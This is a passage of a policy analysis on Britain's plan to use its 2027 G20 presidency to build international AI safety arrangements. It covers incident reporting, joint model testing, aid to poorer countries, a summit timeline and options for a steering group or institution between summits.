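Countries that neither build frontier models nor regulate them effectively have the most to gain from international standards but are least able to insist on them, as The Next Web points out. Burnham has offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise. The Carolina Principles support capacity building, and the 22 leaders want trusted evaluation available in every region. According to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, the G20's 2025 Johannesburg declaration also tied AI to development, though the United States did not help to negotiate it in person.

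Few governments would object to a package in principle, but finance ministries may object to the cost, and the United States and China will each worry that the other's help will be tied to its own technology. Britain's latest budget includes £500 million for testing and cyber defences, but much of that is for protecting British institutions.

Such help is the best thing Britain can offer members that care more about access than extreme risk. In return, they could name incident offices and support the testing work. A promise of help is also easy to check if it states the amount, the recipient and the date, and separates new money from old. The $1.1 trillion headline figure from London in 2009 mixed the two. But help could crowd out everything else. A summit can easily agree on spreading AI's benefits while leaving out its risks, as India's declaration showed.

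### Which items belong together?

The first three items and technical help would make a plausible package. Companies would accept outside evaluators and in return get one examination that several governments recognised. China would take part in reporting and joint tests in exchange for a say in the methods. Poorer countries would get training and warnings in return for supporting rules they had limited power to shape. The United States would get international standards that American companies want, without a new regulator or UN body.

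The limit on self-improving systems should stay outside that deal. If Britain made the whole package depend on it, one government's refusal could block the reporting system too. Governments that want to go further could sign a separate text in Manchester that others could join later, as groups of countries did with the joint commitments, called "gift baskets", at the nuclear security summits.

A separate text also offers a way round the G20's consensus rule. One person familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the approach had to resemble a "coalition of the willing", and another thought success would be a huge victory for middle powers. But a coalition without the United States and China would cover very few frontier developers. Writing for Chatham House, a London think tank, Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs both countries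 on board. Without them, middle powers can set up incident offices and train evaluators, but they can't get access to most frontier models.

### From Florida to Manchester

Jonathan Black, one of Britain's two Bletchley negotiators and a former G20 sherpa, told Politico that the first sherpa meetings in December or January and the March meeting usually shape what leaders will try to agree. That leaves less time than the November date implies. The events in the table come from published plans or Black's description. The last column is one possible schedule for the package.

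| Date | Event | What Britain would need by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Florida summit | The AI Security Institute publishes proposed international standards | A text short and precise enough for other governments to mark up |
| Mid-December 2026 | G20 leaders meet in Florida; Britain takes over the presidency | American and Chinese consent to let officials discuss the items |
| December 2026 or January 2027 | First sherpa meeting | One rich and one emerging country to lead work on each item |
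| March 2027 | Further sherpa meeting | A decision on which items stay in the package |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | Named incident offices, a first test call and a joint model test |
| September or October 2027 | No event announced | An independent progress report, while sherpas can still act on it |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 leaders meet in Manchester | A finished text, with only one or two disputes left for leaders |

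The Geneva summit is the most useful date before Manchester, because companies are due to take part as well as governments. The companies could make their promises on access in public there, five months before G20 leaders decide whether to build on them. Countries outside the G20 could also comment on the reporting system before it is final.

However, Britain does not control that agenda. France dropped the Seoul work on risk thresholds when it hosted, and Switzerland could also prefer other subjects. With two AI summits in five months, a reluctant government could also sign the weaker text at the first and cite it as a reason not to sign the stronger one at the second. British and Swiss officials could reduce this risk by agreeing early that Geneva would cover companies and testing, and Manchester would cover governments' obligations to one another.

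### Can action wait until November 2027?

Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards and that international work should start immediately, though his plan still targets that date. The financial response he admires moved much faster. The G20's first leaders' summit and its London summit were five months apart, while the Manchester summit comes more than eleven months after the one in Florida.

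Several items don't need to wait for anyone. Britain could name its own incident office in January and invite others to call it. Members of the testing network could run a joint test in the spring. Britain could also ask the six companies in the White House Accord to publish who their auditors are and what access they will have, as soon as they appoint them. The British government's cyber security bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Although it covers a different kind of event, it could provide a tested form and deadline for reporting AI incidents.

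Acting early would slightly weaken Britain's bargaining position, because if it gives away the institute's help in January, it can't trade that help for anything in November. But if the institute's warning is even roughly right, a few months of working incident reports would matter more. Early action would also let leaders use the Manchester summit to review existing arrangements, correct what had failed and add the countries that had stayed out, instead of announcing a system that officials would start building in 2028.

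The talks on self-improving systems are harder to bring forward, because officials have no agreed definition. Writing one is the first task, and because it is technical, the sherpas could give it to the testing institutes in January with a deadline of June.

### Keeping the work going between summits

The AI summits have no permanent staff, and each host can ignore what the previous one started. Velasco and colleagues recommended meetings between summits, and several proposals go further. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that the UN dialogue work over several years towards a "Global AI Governance Roadmap". Governments and the UN's scientific panel would develop one of its annexes, a common framework for testing frontier models. Carney has proposed a global body for technological stability to help set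 rules, and the 22 leaders want UN members to explore creating an institution with a role in verification.

| Arrangement | Who would take part | What would carry over | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering group of past, present and future hosts | A handful of governments | A list of promises and the dates for reporting on them | It cannot commit anyone else, and no AI summit host has been American or Chinese |
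| The existing testing network | Nine countries and the EU | Test methods and staff who know one another | China is outside, and the network deals only with technical questions |
| A UN roadmap over several years | All 193 UN members | A work plan with annexes | Agreement among so many governments is slow, and Washington opposes global governance of AI |
| A new international institution | Open to negotiation | Permanent staff, and possibly powers to verify | Governments have not agreed on its powers, budget or thresholds |

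A steering group is the only new arrangement that could start before Geneva. The G20 already has a version of it, the "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts, which would keep the United States involved during Britain's year. Britain could attach a small AI secretariat to the troika and lend it staff from the AI Security Institute. The secretariat would only keep the original wording of each promise, collect progress reports and hand both to the next host.

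That would not settle who does the verification. The testing network could do some of it for its own members, but China would need either an invitation or a parallel arrangement it trusted. A UN roadmap could more credibly include everyone, and it could take over later, once governments have a few procedures that work. If governments created an institution first and decided its tasks afterwards, they would probably spend Britain's entire presidency negotiating membership and money.
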